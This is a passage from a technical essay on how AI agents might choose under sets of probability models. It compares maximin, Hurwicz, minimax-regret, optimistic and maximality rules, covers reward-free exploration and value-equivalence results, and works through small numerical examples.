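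Suppose the cases are machines that each output 0 or 1. One machine always outputs 0, but the learner doesn't know which. Every other machine can output either number. Predicting {0} is a mistake if the output is 1. Predicting {0, 1} is a mistake on the machine that always outputs 0, but the learner never finds out, because 0 is in the predicted set.

One strategy is to predict {0, 1} for the first 100 runs of each machine. If those outputs are all 0, the learner then predicts {0} until the machine outputs a 1, and {0, 1} from then on. Over 10,000 rounds, this strategy makes at most 100 mistakes on the exceptional machine and at most one on each of the others. Each of those mistakes on the other machines can happen only after 100 runs of that machine, so there are at most 99 of them.

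No deterministic strategy can do much better. If the learner ever predicts {0, 1} for 100 runs in a row on a machine that has only output 0, that machine may be the exceptional one, and the learner has made 100 mistakes. Otherwise, an opponent can have each machine output 0 until the learner predicts {0}, and then output 1. The learner then makes a mistake on each machine within 100 rounds, which again adds up to 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

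The fewest mistakes a learner can guarantee over N rounds therefore grow as √N. Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, every class of hypotheses has a mistake bound that is constant, grows as √N, or grows in proportion to N. In the last case, the learner may never improve. None of this involves a reward function, so an agent can learn an ambiguous model and keep it for later.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves that a countable class of hypotheses is learnable if every finite subset of it is. One can add hypotheses gradually by giving more patient agents policies that do well under more of them, so that any given hypothesis is covered once the agent is patient enough. Learnability in this sense depends on the reward, since it requires the agent's regret to vanish.

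### Using the set afterwards

An agent that has learned a set of distributions still needs a decision rule suited to that set. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) treats learning the set and choosing the rule as separate questions. It also starts from a mixture of programs, some of which stop making predictions. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies or as complete ignorance about what comes next. Under the second interpretation, the programs define a credal set containing every distribution that divides the missing probability among the possible continuations.

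In one of their examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for its first action and 2 for its second. Whenever it takes the second action, there is a probability of ½ that the predictions end before it gets the reward. With weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on for successive steps, always taking the first action is worth 1. If rewards count as 0 after the predictions end, always taking the second action is worth

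2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

If the lowest possible reward is 0, a maximin agent that interprets the gap as ignorance gets the same values, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 forever.

If 3 is subtracted from every possible reward, the standard formula still counts 0 after the predictions end. The first policy is then worth −2 and the second −1/3, so the agent chooses the second, under which it probably dies soon. For the maximin agent, the worst continuation is now a reward of −3 forever. Its two values become −2 and −7/3, so it still prefers the first policy. Its choice stays the same because the rewards it assumes after the predictions end shift by the same amount as all the others.

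Kosoy's forecaster fills gaps without a reward function, because each forecast is a single distribution. But an agent that maximizes expected reward under these forecasts has no guarantee, because the forecasts may be too optimistic. The pessimistic bettor in Appel and Kosoy's market guards against this optimism. Without the bettor, the market's predictions would not depend on the reward function, but the agent would lose that protection.

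### Why a limited agent should model what matters to it

Guarantees that don't use a reward function still need a measure of accuracy. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, mistakes about all machines count equally, even if nobody will ever use some of them. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, errors about the near future count for more than errors about the remote future. An agent with limited memory has to choose which errors to accept, and its reward is arguably the obvious basis for that choice.

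Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every state s, every policy π in the first set and every v in the second, they give the same result for

Σ π(a) [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)v(s′)]

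where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is one backup for the policy π. If the models agree on rewards and the set of policies contains every policy, they only have to agree on the average Σ p(s′)v(s′) for each state, action and v.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, with rewards of 10, 4 and 1 and true probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The average reward is 4.3. A model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 also gives 4.3, so it is just as good for predicting the average reward. If the reward function instead gave 10 for the second state and 0 for the others, the true average would be 5, but the model would give 2.

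With 100 possible next states, a distribution has 99 free numbers, and each v fixes at most one of them, so a single v leaves at least 98 free. Adding policies and functions reduces the set of equivalent models, and with enough of them only the true model remains. A model that serves every reward is therefore the limiting and most demanding case. On small tasks, Grimm and colleagues found that models with restricted capacity led to better policies when trained to get values right than when trained to make the observed transitions as likely as possible.

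The principle helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's program for playing Go, chess and Atari games. MuZero's model predicts rewards, values and its own choices of action, but is not trained to reconstruct the board. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm and colleagues required a model to match the environment on the full value of each policy instead of on single Bellman backups. Such a model is enough to find an optimal policy, even if it is wrong about features that never affect the reward.

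Training a model only on values can also distort it. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker et al., 2025) shows that losses like MuZero's don't always lead to the correct model, and proposes corrections. Suppose the next state is worth 10 or 0 with equal chances, and the loss is the squared difference between the value of a state drawn from the model and the value of the real next state. A model with the right probabilities has an average loss of 50, while a model that always predicts a state worth 5 has a loss of only 25. Both models get the average value right, but the second would mislead the agent if a different reward function made the state it predicts especially valuable.

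Value equivalence is a strong argument against requiring reusable knowledge if the agent will only ever have one reward function. The agents in work on value equivalence maximize ordinary expected reward, so the dependence on reward is not unique to maximin. Appel and Kosoy apply much the same idea to worst cases when they keep only one inequality for each state of a robust MDP.

A particular goal can also lead a learner to knowledge that is useful beyond that goal. One comment under *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* gives the example of someone who reads a physics textbook to program a simulation. The commenter adds that famous mathematical problems are often bets that solving them will require a better theory of their area. Such a bet fails if standard techniques are enough. Likewise, an agent pursuing a reward learns a great deal if the task requires understanding, but very little if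 there is a shortcut, such as action B in the problem with two actions.

### What independence from reward costs

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) measured how much more data an agent needs if the data must be good enough for any reward function it might later receive. The agent first explores an ordinary MDP in episodes without seeing any rewards. It then receives a reward function and, without collecting more data, has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best.

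With S states, K actions and H steps per episode, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as

H⁵S²K/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that matter less for small ε. They also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²K/ε² episodes in some MDPs. An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about H³SK/ε². The cost of being ready for anything is therefore an extra factor of S.

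This factor arises because the agent has to learn each transition distribution as a whole, whereas an agent with one reward function needs only an average. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal chances, and the agent estimates these chances from how often each state has followed. If 50 of the states are worth 1 and the others 0, the estimated value of the action is off by 0.05 on average after about 64 observations. If someone instead chooses the reward function after seeing the agent's data, and gives a reward of 1 to exactly those states that came up more often than expected, it takes about 6,300 observations for the average error to fall to 0.05.

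In the exploration phase, Jin and colleagues' algorithm sets its own reward for reaching each state and learns a policy that reaches that state reliably. It then collects data by following these policies. It can neglect states that are very hard to reach, because they can't contribute much to the total reward under any reward function.

Preparing for a limited number of reward functions takes much less data than preparing for all possible ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a list of reward functions that is fixed before the agent explores but hidden from it. If the list's length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem and ε is small enough, about H³SK/ε² episodes suffice for every function on the list. The agent needs hardly more data than if it had known a single reward function, because a longer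 list adds only a logarithmic factor. Their method also handles arbitrary reward functions, including any that an adversary designs after the exploration, with about H³S²K/ε² episodes.

These results weaken the argument against maximin because knowledge that serves every conceivable reward takes S times as much data, which may not be worth collecting for an agent with thousands of states. They also support the argument, because knowledge that serves a long list of plausible rewards takes little extra data if the agent explores for that purpose, and a maximin agent with one reward function has no incentive to do so.

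They all concern MDPs with one true set of transition probabilities. If nature may change the probabilities after exploration, even unlimited data may not be enough to find the best robust policy. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. Suppose the agent never reaches a certain room while it explores, but a total-variation ball lets nature later send it there with probability 0.1. The agent can't learn what to do in the room, so it can't find the best robust policy.

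Lu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, under the best robust policy, the lowest-valued state has a value of 0. A state in which the agent has failed for good would satisfy this. Nature can then do no worse than send the agent to such a state, so not knowing about the room doesn't hurt the agent. But whether a state has a value of 0 depends on the reward function. An agent that prepares for arbitrary rewards therefore can't rely on this assumption, while one that prepares for a list of reward functions can if every function on the list satisfies it.

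### Agents that are good at many things

For agents that need to pursue many different goals, one result favours reusable knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models* that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal that combines up to n steps of a certain kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

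An observer can then recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with an unknown probability p. The observer asks the agent to try the action n times, and lets it aim either for at most k successes or for more than k. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. It switches from one to the other when k is about np, and this reveals p. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered probability is at most

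√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.06. If the agent is competent only at goals it can reach in a single step, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

If the observer applies the same procedure to a maximin agent that knows only that p lies in [0.2, 0.8], the observer concludes that p is about 0.5, whatever its true value. The agent rates "at most k successes" by its probability at p = 0.8 and "more than k successes" by its probability at p = 0.2, the worst case for each. With 100 attempts, these two probabilities are about equal when k is 50. If p is 0.8 and k is 60, the agent aims for at most 60 successes, even though the probability of that is less than 1 in 10,000.

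This agent isn't competent in the required sense, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. To become competent at these goals, it would have to narrow its interval until it had nearly the right value of p. A maximin agent that is competent at many goals must therefore learn much the same facts as any other agent, as long as the environment has fixed probabilities to find. The theorem doesn't cover environments in which p keeps changing without any pattern, or agents with only one goal.

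### Choice, belief and exploration

The argument fails as an objection to maximin as a rule of choice. An agent has to consider the value of x and y when it decides whether to take A. If it filled the gaps in its model the same way for every reward function, it would be acting on a single distribution and would no longer be ambiguity-averse. A better criticism of maximin is that it can remain just as pessimistic about a model that has predicted well for years. The agent in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) has a prior over several models but fears that the true one is missing, and its fear subsides when a model explains its observations well. In the long run it may behave like an ordinary Bayesian, behave like a maximin agent, or follow the intermediate rule known as robust control, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes it dissatisfied with its models. Its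 caution depends on its models' record, which a change of reward doesn't erase.

The argument works against maximin as a theory of belief only if the worst-case model is taken to be what the agent believes. The theorems on incomplete models show that an agent can learn credal sets without a reward function, and it can apply them to any reward function it gets later. But it has to store them separately from anything that already includes its rewards, such as the pairs (m, b) after an update or the predictions of a market with a pessimistic bettor. It could run a second market without that bettor and save its predictions. This would roughly double the computation needed for forecasting, and the agent would still have to add the pessimism again for each new reward function.

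An agent may also improve its model by thinking, without seeing anything new. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can accommodate this to some extent, because the agent can treat the output of a computation as another observation and have hypotheses that rely on it. It can then discard those hypotheses if the computation proves unreliable. This works in principle, but an agent that represented all its knowledge as programs it can't inspect would learn slowly and need a lot of computation.

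The argument is strongest against using maximin to guide exploration. An agent with r₁ whose only hypothesis is the interval [0.2, 0.8] never has a reason to try A. But trying A 1,000 times over a million steps would reduce the guaranteed total by at most 200 out of 400,000. If θ is constant, these trials would very probably give its value to within about 0.04, an estimate the agent would need under r₂. A designer who expects the reward to change can require such trials or give the agent a reward function that already includes the later tasks.

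The trials are useful only if the agent also has narrower hypotheses that connect their results with the future, for example that θ is constant or stays above 0.6. It must give these hypotheses enough weight for the results to affect its choice.

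## Other decision rules for sets of models

An agent can hold a set of models without planning for the worst one. In the two-action problem, A yields x with probability θ in [0.2, 0.8] and y otherwise, while B always yields z, which is worth 0.4. The maximin agent takes B and gives no weight to the possibility that A is worth 0.8. The table compares maximin with four other rules. As before, r₁ gives 1 for x and 0 for y, and r₂ gives the reverse.

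| Rule | Action A | Action B | Choice | θ that determines A's score (r₁; r₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | worth 0.2 | worth 0.4 | B | 0.2; 0.8 |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | worth 0.5 | worth 0.4 | A | both ends; both ends |
| Minimax regret | loses up to 0.2 | loses up to 0.4 | A | 0.2; 0.8 |
| Optimism | worth 0.8 | worth 0.4 | A | 0.8; 0.2 |
| Maximality | worth 0.2 to 0.8 | worth 0.4 | either | all; all |

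### Weighing the best case against the worst

The Hurwicz rule gives a weight of t to the best case and 1 − t to the worst. The value of A is then

0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t

so the agent takes A whenever t is above 1/3. With t = 0 the rule is maximin, and with t = 1 it is pure optimism.

At t = ½, the agent values A as a Bayesian with an average θ of 0.5 would, whatever x and y are worth. This apparent independence from reward arises only because the interval is symmetric about its midpoint. Suppose an agent knows nothing about which of three outcomes will occur. With t = ½, it values a bet on any one of them at ½, and a bet that wins on either of two at ½ as well. These values can't come from a single distribution, because the bet on two outcomes would then be worth the sum of the bets on each.

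The rule can also describe the minority of Ellsberg's subjects, whose choices no credal set could explain under maximin. It values a bet on black at 2t/3 and a bet on "red or yellow" at 1/3 + 2t/3. The bets on red and on "black or yellow" are worth 1/3 and 2/3 as before. The agent chooses as the majority did when t is below ½ and as the minority did when t is above ½. The credal set does not determine t, so t has to come from the agent's taste or its designer's.

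### Minimax regret

The minimax-regret rule picks the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much an action loses compared with the best action under the same model. With r₁, taking A has a regret of 0.2 if θ is 0.2, and taking B has a regret of 0.4 if θ is 0.8. An agent that can randomize does better. If it takes A with probability q, its expected regret is 0.2q when θ is 0.2 and 0.4(1 − q) when θ is 0.8. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 2/3, which gives a maximum regret of 2/15, or about 0.13.

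Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret to maximin because a model in which all rewards are zero would give every policy the same worst case under maximin. Such a model doesn't affect the regret rule, since every policy has zero regret under it. They also show that the minimax theorem applies to regret under the conditions given earlier, so the best randomized policy is also optimal for a Bayesian whose belief makes the expected regret as high as possible. With r₁, this belief gives θ = 0.8 a probability of 1/3 and θ = 0.2 a probability of 2/3, for an average of 0.4. With r₂, the probabilities are reversed and the average is 0.6, so the regret rule still depends on the reward function.

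The minimax-regret choice also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent can't randomize and gets a third action, worth 1 − θ under r₁. At θ = 0.2 the best action is then worth 0.8, so A loses 0.6. The third action loses 0.6 at θ = 0.8, and B never loses more than 0.4. The agent therefore switches from A to B because of an action it doesn't take. A maximin agent would take B with or without the third action.

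Unlike maximin, the regret rule gives an agent with this interval a reason to explore if θ is constant. Over 10,000 steps with r₁, always taking A could lose 2,000 and always taking B could lose 4,000. An agent that tries A 500 times and then sticks with whichever action looks better has an expected loss of at most about 100.

Exploration doesn't help if θ can change at every step and the policy is compared with someone who always knows its current value. Nature can then draw a new θ at each step, with the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 above, and every policy loses at least 2/15 per step on average.

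Kosoy has pointed out that minimax regret can be treated as a special case of maximin. A general infra-Bayesian belief can express a minimum reward that the agent must earn under each model, and this minimum can differ between models. For minimax regret, the minimum is the best reward available under the model, minus an allowance that the agent makes as small as possible.

The pairs (m, b) from the infra-Bayesian theory can show this in the two-action problem. Let b be 0.8 minus the best reward available under the model. With r₁, the best reward is 0.4 at θ = 0.2 and 0.8 at θ = 0.8, so the constants are 0.4 and 0. The lowest values are then

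A: the smaller of 0.2 + 0.4 and 0.8 + 0, which is 0.6

B: the smaller of 0.4 + 0.4 and 0.4 + 0, which is 0.4

Each result is 0.8 minus the action's maximum regret, so maximin over these pairs chooses A. But the reward function is now part of the belief. Switching to r₂ swaps the two constants, and adding an action can change them. Kosoy's construction works equally well for other requirements, such as doing at least as well as some fixed policy. She acknowledges that this generality can be a drawback, because it puts few constraints on what an agent should do. Those constraints have to come from results about which beliefs an agent can learn.

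### Optimism

The optimistic rule picks the policy whose best expected reward across the models in the set is highest. In the two-action problem, it chooses A, as if θ were 0.8 under r₁ and 0.2 under r₂. If z were worth 0.7, it would still choose A under both reward functions, although no single θ makes A the better choice under both. Optimism therefore depends on the reward function as much as maximin does, but it evaluates each policy under the most favourable model instead of the least favourable.

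Its advantage is that it leads the agent to explore. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) considers an agent with a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is true. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most and follows the best policy for it. If an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes it from the list and chooses again in the same way from those left. If observations never contradict the chosen environment, the agent earns the most it could in that environment, which is at least as much as the best policy for the true environment would earn.

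Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, extend this method to partial hypotheses called laws, which predict only some features of what follows an action. One of their laws is that an agent that walks to the coffee machine ends up there. This law doesn't predict whether there will be a crowd at the machine, so the agent assigns that a probability based on which features of the world tend to occur together. For instance, a crowd is less likely after five on a Friday. The agent starts with few laws and adds more over time. It is most likely to add simple laws that fit the evidence, and it drops any law that an observation contradicts.

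Working with laws greatly reduces the number of mistakes an agent might make. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove error bounds that grow with the number of laws instead of the number of environments. Suppose each of 20 features has two competing laws, one of them true. The laws combine into more than a million environments, but observations can contradict the agent at most 20 times, because each contradiction rules out at least one of the 20 false laws.

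This is close to the incremental learning that maximin seemed to hinder. The agent fills the gaps in its laws without regard to reward, and a law it has refuted stays refuted when its goals change. But the reward still determines which laws it tests. As Sunehag and Hutter explain, an optimistic agent checks whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether something is bad or very bad. For example, if z were worth 0.9, the agent would never take A under r₁ or r₂ and would learn nothing about θ.

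They regard this as a virtue, since some methods of exploration waste time on options that can't be the best. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent has no reason to try the first, even though its value is more uncertain. They would let an agent choose a third option, worth between 0.2 and 0.85, over both. A Bayesian who had a uniform belief about each value and considered only the immediate reward would take the second option, because it would value the second at 0.75 and the third at 0.525.

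Optimism is dangerous where there are traps. In the earlier example with two directions, one of which is permanently bad, an optimist picks one anyway. Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster under some model, then choose optimistically among the rest. In this example that would rule out both directions, so the agent would have to reconsider them. The error bounds don't protect against traps either, because an agent that destroys itself makes no further errors.

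The guarantees also require the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, or to be added to them eventually. Suppose the optimist's only hypothesis is that θ can take any value in [0.2, 0.8] at each step. No observation can rule out that θ will be 0.8 at the next step, so with r₁ the agent takes A forever, even if θ is always 0.2 and B would earn twice as much. Kosoy's algorithm for bandits avoids this because it is optimistic only about which hypothesis is true.

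### Leaving options unranked

Another rule, maximality, ranks one option above another only if the first has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. It permits every option that no other option ranks above. Peter Walley's theory of lower previsions includes this rule. Sunehag and Hutter mention a pessimistic version of their own axioms, under which an agent accepts a bet only if every distribution favours it. Such an agent would accept a bet that pays one option's reward minus another's in essentially the same cases where maximality ranks the first option above the second.

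In the two-action problem, the value of A minus the value of B is between −0.2 and 0.4 under either reward function, so maximality permits both actions. This differs from indifference, because adding 0.01 to B's reward would make an indifferent agent choose B but would leave A and B unranked under maximality.

The rule never selects a particular θ, so it doesn't make the agent act as if x were unlikely when it wants x. The reward function still determines which facts are enough to decide between the actions. If the agent learns that θ is at least 0.5, A is worth at least 0.5 under r₁, so the agent must take it. Under r₂, A is worth between 0.2 and 0.5, so the agent may still take either action.

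However, maximality often doesn't settle which action to take. It permits an agent to explore, but also never to try A. A series of permitted choices can even add up to a sure loss. Suppose an agent with r₁ holds A, which is worth θ, and pays 0.1 to exchange it for B. This leaves it with 0.3, which is unranked against θ. It then pays another 0.1 to get A back. After both fees, this is worth θ − 0.2, which is unranked against 0.3. The agent has paid 0.2 to end up where it started. If it applied the rule to whole plans, it would reject this one, because keeping A is better by 0.2 under every model.

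### Which rules allow learning

Kosoy proposed comparing decision rules by whether an agent can learn under them. In her test, a rule D gives each credal set a score, and the agent wants the policy that leads to the highest-scoring set. Each set contains distributions over short sequences of actions and observations, sampled from a random time in the agent's discounted future. Learnability is defined as before, but with D's score replacing the lowest expected reward.

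Maximin and every Hurwicz mixture of the best and worst cases for one reward function pass the test for environments with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy also conjectures that a rule passes if adding distributions to the set never lowers the score. Optimism is such a rule, and an optimistic agent can in effect assume that whatever the set leaves open will turn out in its favor. The test does not apply to minimax regret, because a policy's regret depends on what other policies would have earned.

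Adding the worst cases for two different rewards does not always pass. For example, a robot with two goals plans each morning, before it knows the weather, either to clean the house or to work in the garden. On a fine day it carries out its plan and earns 0.8 for cleaning or 1 for gardening. On a wet day it can't use the garden, so it cleans and earns 0.8 whatever it planned. The robot scores a policy by adding the lowest average reward for cleaning to the lowest average reward for gardening.

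| Hypothesis | Always plan to clean | Always plan to garden |
|---|---|---|
| Every day is fine | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Any weather is possible | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Under the second hypothesis, always planning to garden scores 0 because its worst case is a run of wet days, whereas the worst case for cleaning is a run of fine days.

Suppose every day so far has been fine. Both hypotheses are consistent with this, and more fine days can never rule out the second. If the robot plans to garden on a share q of days for as long as the weather stays fine, its score falls at least 0.8q short of the best possible under the second hypothesis and 0.2(1 − q) short under the first. At least one of these shortfalls is 0.16 or more, whatever q is and however patient the robot is.

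The problem disappears if the robot adds the two rewards before it looks for the worst case. Planning to garden then earns 1 on fine days and 0.8 on wet ones, so it is the best policy under both hypotheses. Under maximin or a Hurwicz mixture with a single reward, earning more in one possible course of events never lowers the score. It can lower the score when the robot finds the worst case for each reward separately, because gardening on fine days earns more in total but reduces the worst-case reward for cleaning.

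For an agent with several goals, adding up separate guarantees for each goal was already known to rank policies wrongly. The test shows that the agent may also be unable to correct this through experience. It should first combine its goals into one reward function, which means deciding how much each goal matters before planning for the worst case. Being pessimistic about one goal and optimistic about another also fails the test in general.

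Kosoy left open whether any other continuous rule passes, and the question still appears to be open. If one does, it could lead to a useful generalization of infra-Bayesianism. If none does, she would count this as a new justification for maximin, since as far as she knew, nobody had used learnability as an axiom for choice. Even then, maximin would not be the only candidate, because the Hurwicz mixtures would remain.

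### Missing probability as death or ignorance

Credal sets can also arise from gaps in an agent's predictions. In the mixture of programs that Wyeth and Hutter consider, some programs predict only a finite stretch of the future. Suppose such a mixture predicts that A will yield x with probability 0.2 and y with probability 0.2, while programs with the remaining 0.6 of the weight predict nothing. If the missing 0.6 represents ignorance, it can be divided between x and y in any way, so θ can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the same interval as before. If the missing 0.6 is a chance of death, neither outcome gets any of it.

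To value an action under the first interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which suits probabilities that do not add up. For rewards that are never negative, it is

∫ ν(reward ≥ b) db

where b runs from 0 upwards and ν is the probability that the mixture definitely assigns to an event. With r₁, action A has a probability of 0.2 of earning at least b for every b between 0 and 1, and no chance of earning more than 1. The integral is therefore 0.2, which is also A's lower expectation. The two always agree for bounded rewards and credal sets that arise from missing probability in this way, so an agent that uses the integral is a maximin agent.

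If death has a reward of 0, the second interpretation also values A at 0.2. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes x worth 0, y worth −1 and B worth −0.6. If the gap means death, A is then worth 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. If it means ignorance, A is worth 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8. As in the earlier example with negative rewards, the agent's choice changes only if the gap means death.

The death and ignorance interpretations can also disagree when all rewards are positive. In Wyeth and Hutter's earlier example, one action earns 1 and the other earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the predictions first. If the end of the predictions means death, with a value of 0, always taking the second action is worth 2/3, compared with 1 for the first. But if it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1, the agent is still guaranteed at least 1 at every later step. Always taking the second action is then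 worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

Treating the gap as ignorance also has a computational advantage. As a computer runs the programs for longer, each new prediction replaces a worst case with something at least as good, so the estimated value of a policy only rises towards the true value. If the gap instead means death and rewards can be negative, a new prediction may replace a reward of 0 with a loss, so the estimate can also fall.

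A third option is to ignore programs that make no prediction and rescale the remaining probabilities. This gives x and y a probability of ½ each, so the agent values A at 0.5 and takes it. The agent now has a single distribution, which does not depend on the reward. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance by itself justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to rescale. The rescaled agent would act the same way if only a tenth as many programs had made a prediction, as long as they were equally divided between x and y.

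### Caution that depends on the evidence

In the rules so far, the degree of caution is fixed. The agent in Lanzani's model, mentioned earlier, becomes more cautious when its models predict badly. For each model q, it values an action at

min over p of [E_p[reward] + (1/λ) × KL(p, q)]

and then averages these values over its beliefs about q, which it updates by Bayes's rule. KL(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, so nature can choose any distribution but pays a price for moving away from the model. The larger λ is, the lower the price and the more cautious the agent.

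Suppose the agent's only model of A is that θ is 0.5. With r₁, the value of A is

−(1/λ) ln(½ + ½e^(−λ))

which is about 0.49 for λ = 0.1, 0.40 for λ = 0.82 and 0.14 for λ = 5. The agent takes A as long as λ is below about 0.82. At that point, the worst θ, once nature has paid its price, is about 0.31. With r₂ it would be about 0.69, so the effective model still changes with the reward.

The agent sets λ by comparing how well its best model fits the data with how well any distribution could have fitted them. Lanzani measures the difference with the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the best-fitting distribution makes the data. If the agent's models are wrong, this ratio keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. An agent he calls statistically sophisticated therefore sets

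λ = (log-likelihood ratio) / (c × number of steps)

where c is a positive constant. A lenient agent lets λ fall to 0 relative to this average, and a demanding agent lets it grow without limit, for example by dividing by the square root of the number of steps.

If the agent settles on an action whose effects one of its models describes correctly, its concern fades and it eventually acts like an ordinary Bayesian, though it may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take. If none of its models is correct for that action, the result depends on the type of agent. A lenient agent acts like a Bayesian who trusts whichever models fit best. A demanding agent follows the maximin rule over every distribution that its models don't exclude outright. In the two-action problem, it would value A at 0, because nature could make the bad outcome certain. A sophisticated agent keeps using the formula above,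 with a λ that reflects how badly its best model fits.

Lanzani argues for the sophisticated agent with two requirements. The first is safety: the agent's long-run average reward is never much below what some action guarantees whatever the outcome. The second is that the agent does nearly as well as possible if one of its models is nearly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent can fail the safety requirement. In his example, an agent can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out. It thinks the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. The data fit 0.4 better than 0.9, so the agent ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per round on average.

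If the same model fits best whatever the agent does, then for any required precision there is a value of c with which the sophisticated agent meets both requirements. On some problems, all lenient agents and all demanding agents fail. The condition on models excludes many bandit problems, in which an agent that cares only about its immediate reward may never try the best lever.

A sophisticated agent may never settle on one action. Lanzani applies this to central banks. A cautious monetary policy has effects that the bank's models explain well, so the bank becomes less concerned about misspecification and adopts a more aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy poorly, so the bank becomes cautious again.

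The same happens in the two-action problem. Suppose θ is 0.75, but the agent's only model of A is still θ = 0.5, and c is 0.1. The log-likelihood ratio grows by about 0.131 each time the agent takes A and not at all when it takes B. If the agent always took A, λ would reach 1.31. Instead, the agent switches to B when λ rises above 0.82, then returns to A after λ falls. In the long run it takes A about 63% of the time.

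This share is the same for both reward functions, because λ measures only how badly the model fits. With r₁, A is worth 0.75, so the agent would do better to take A every time. It earns only about 0.62 per step because it becomes cautious even though the model's error is in its favour. With r₂, A is worth only 0.25, and the agent earns about 0.31, less than the 0.4 that B guarantees. Reducing c to 0.01 makes the agent take A only about 6% of the time. It then earns 0.39 with r₂, close to B's guaranteed 0.4, but only 0.42 with r₁.
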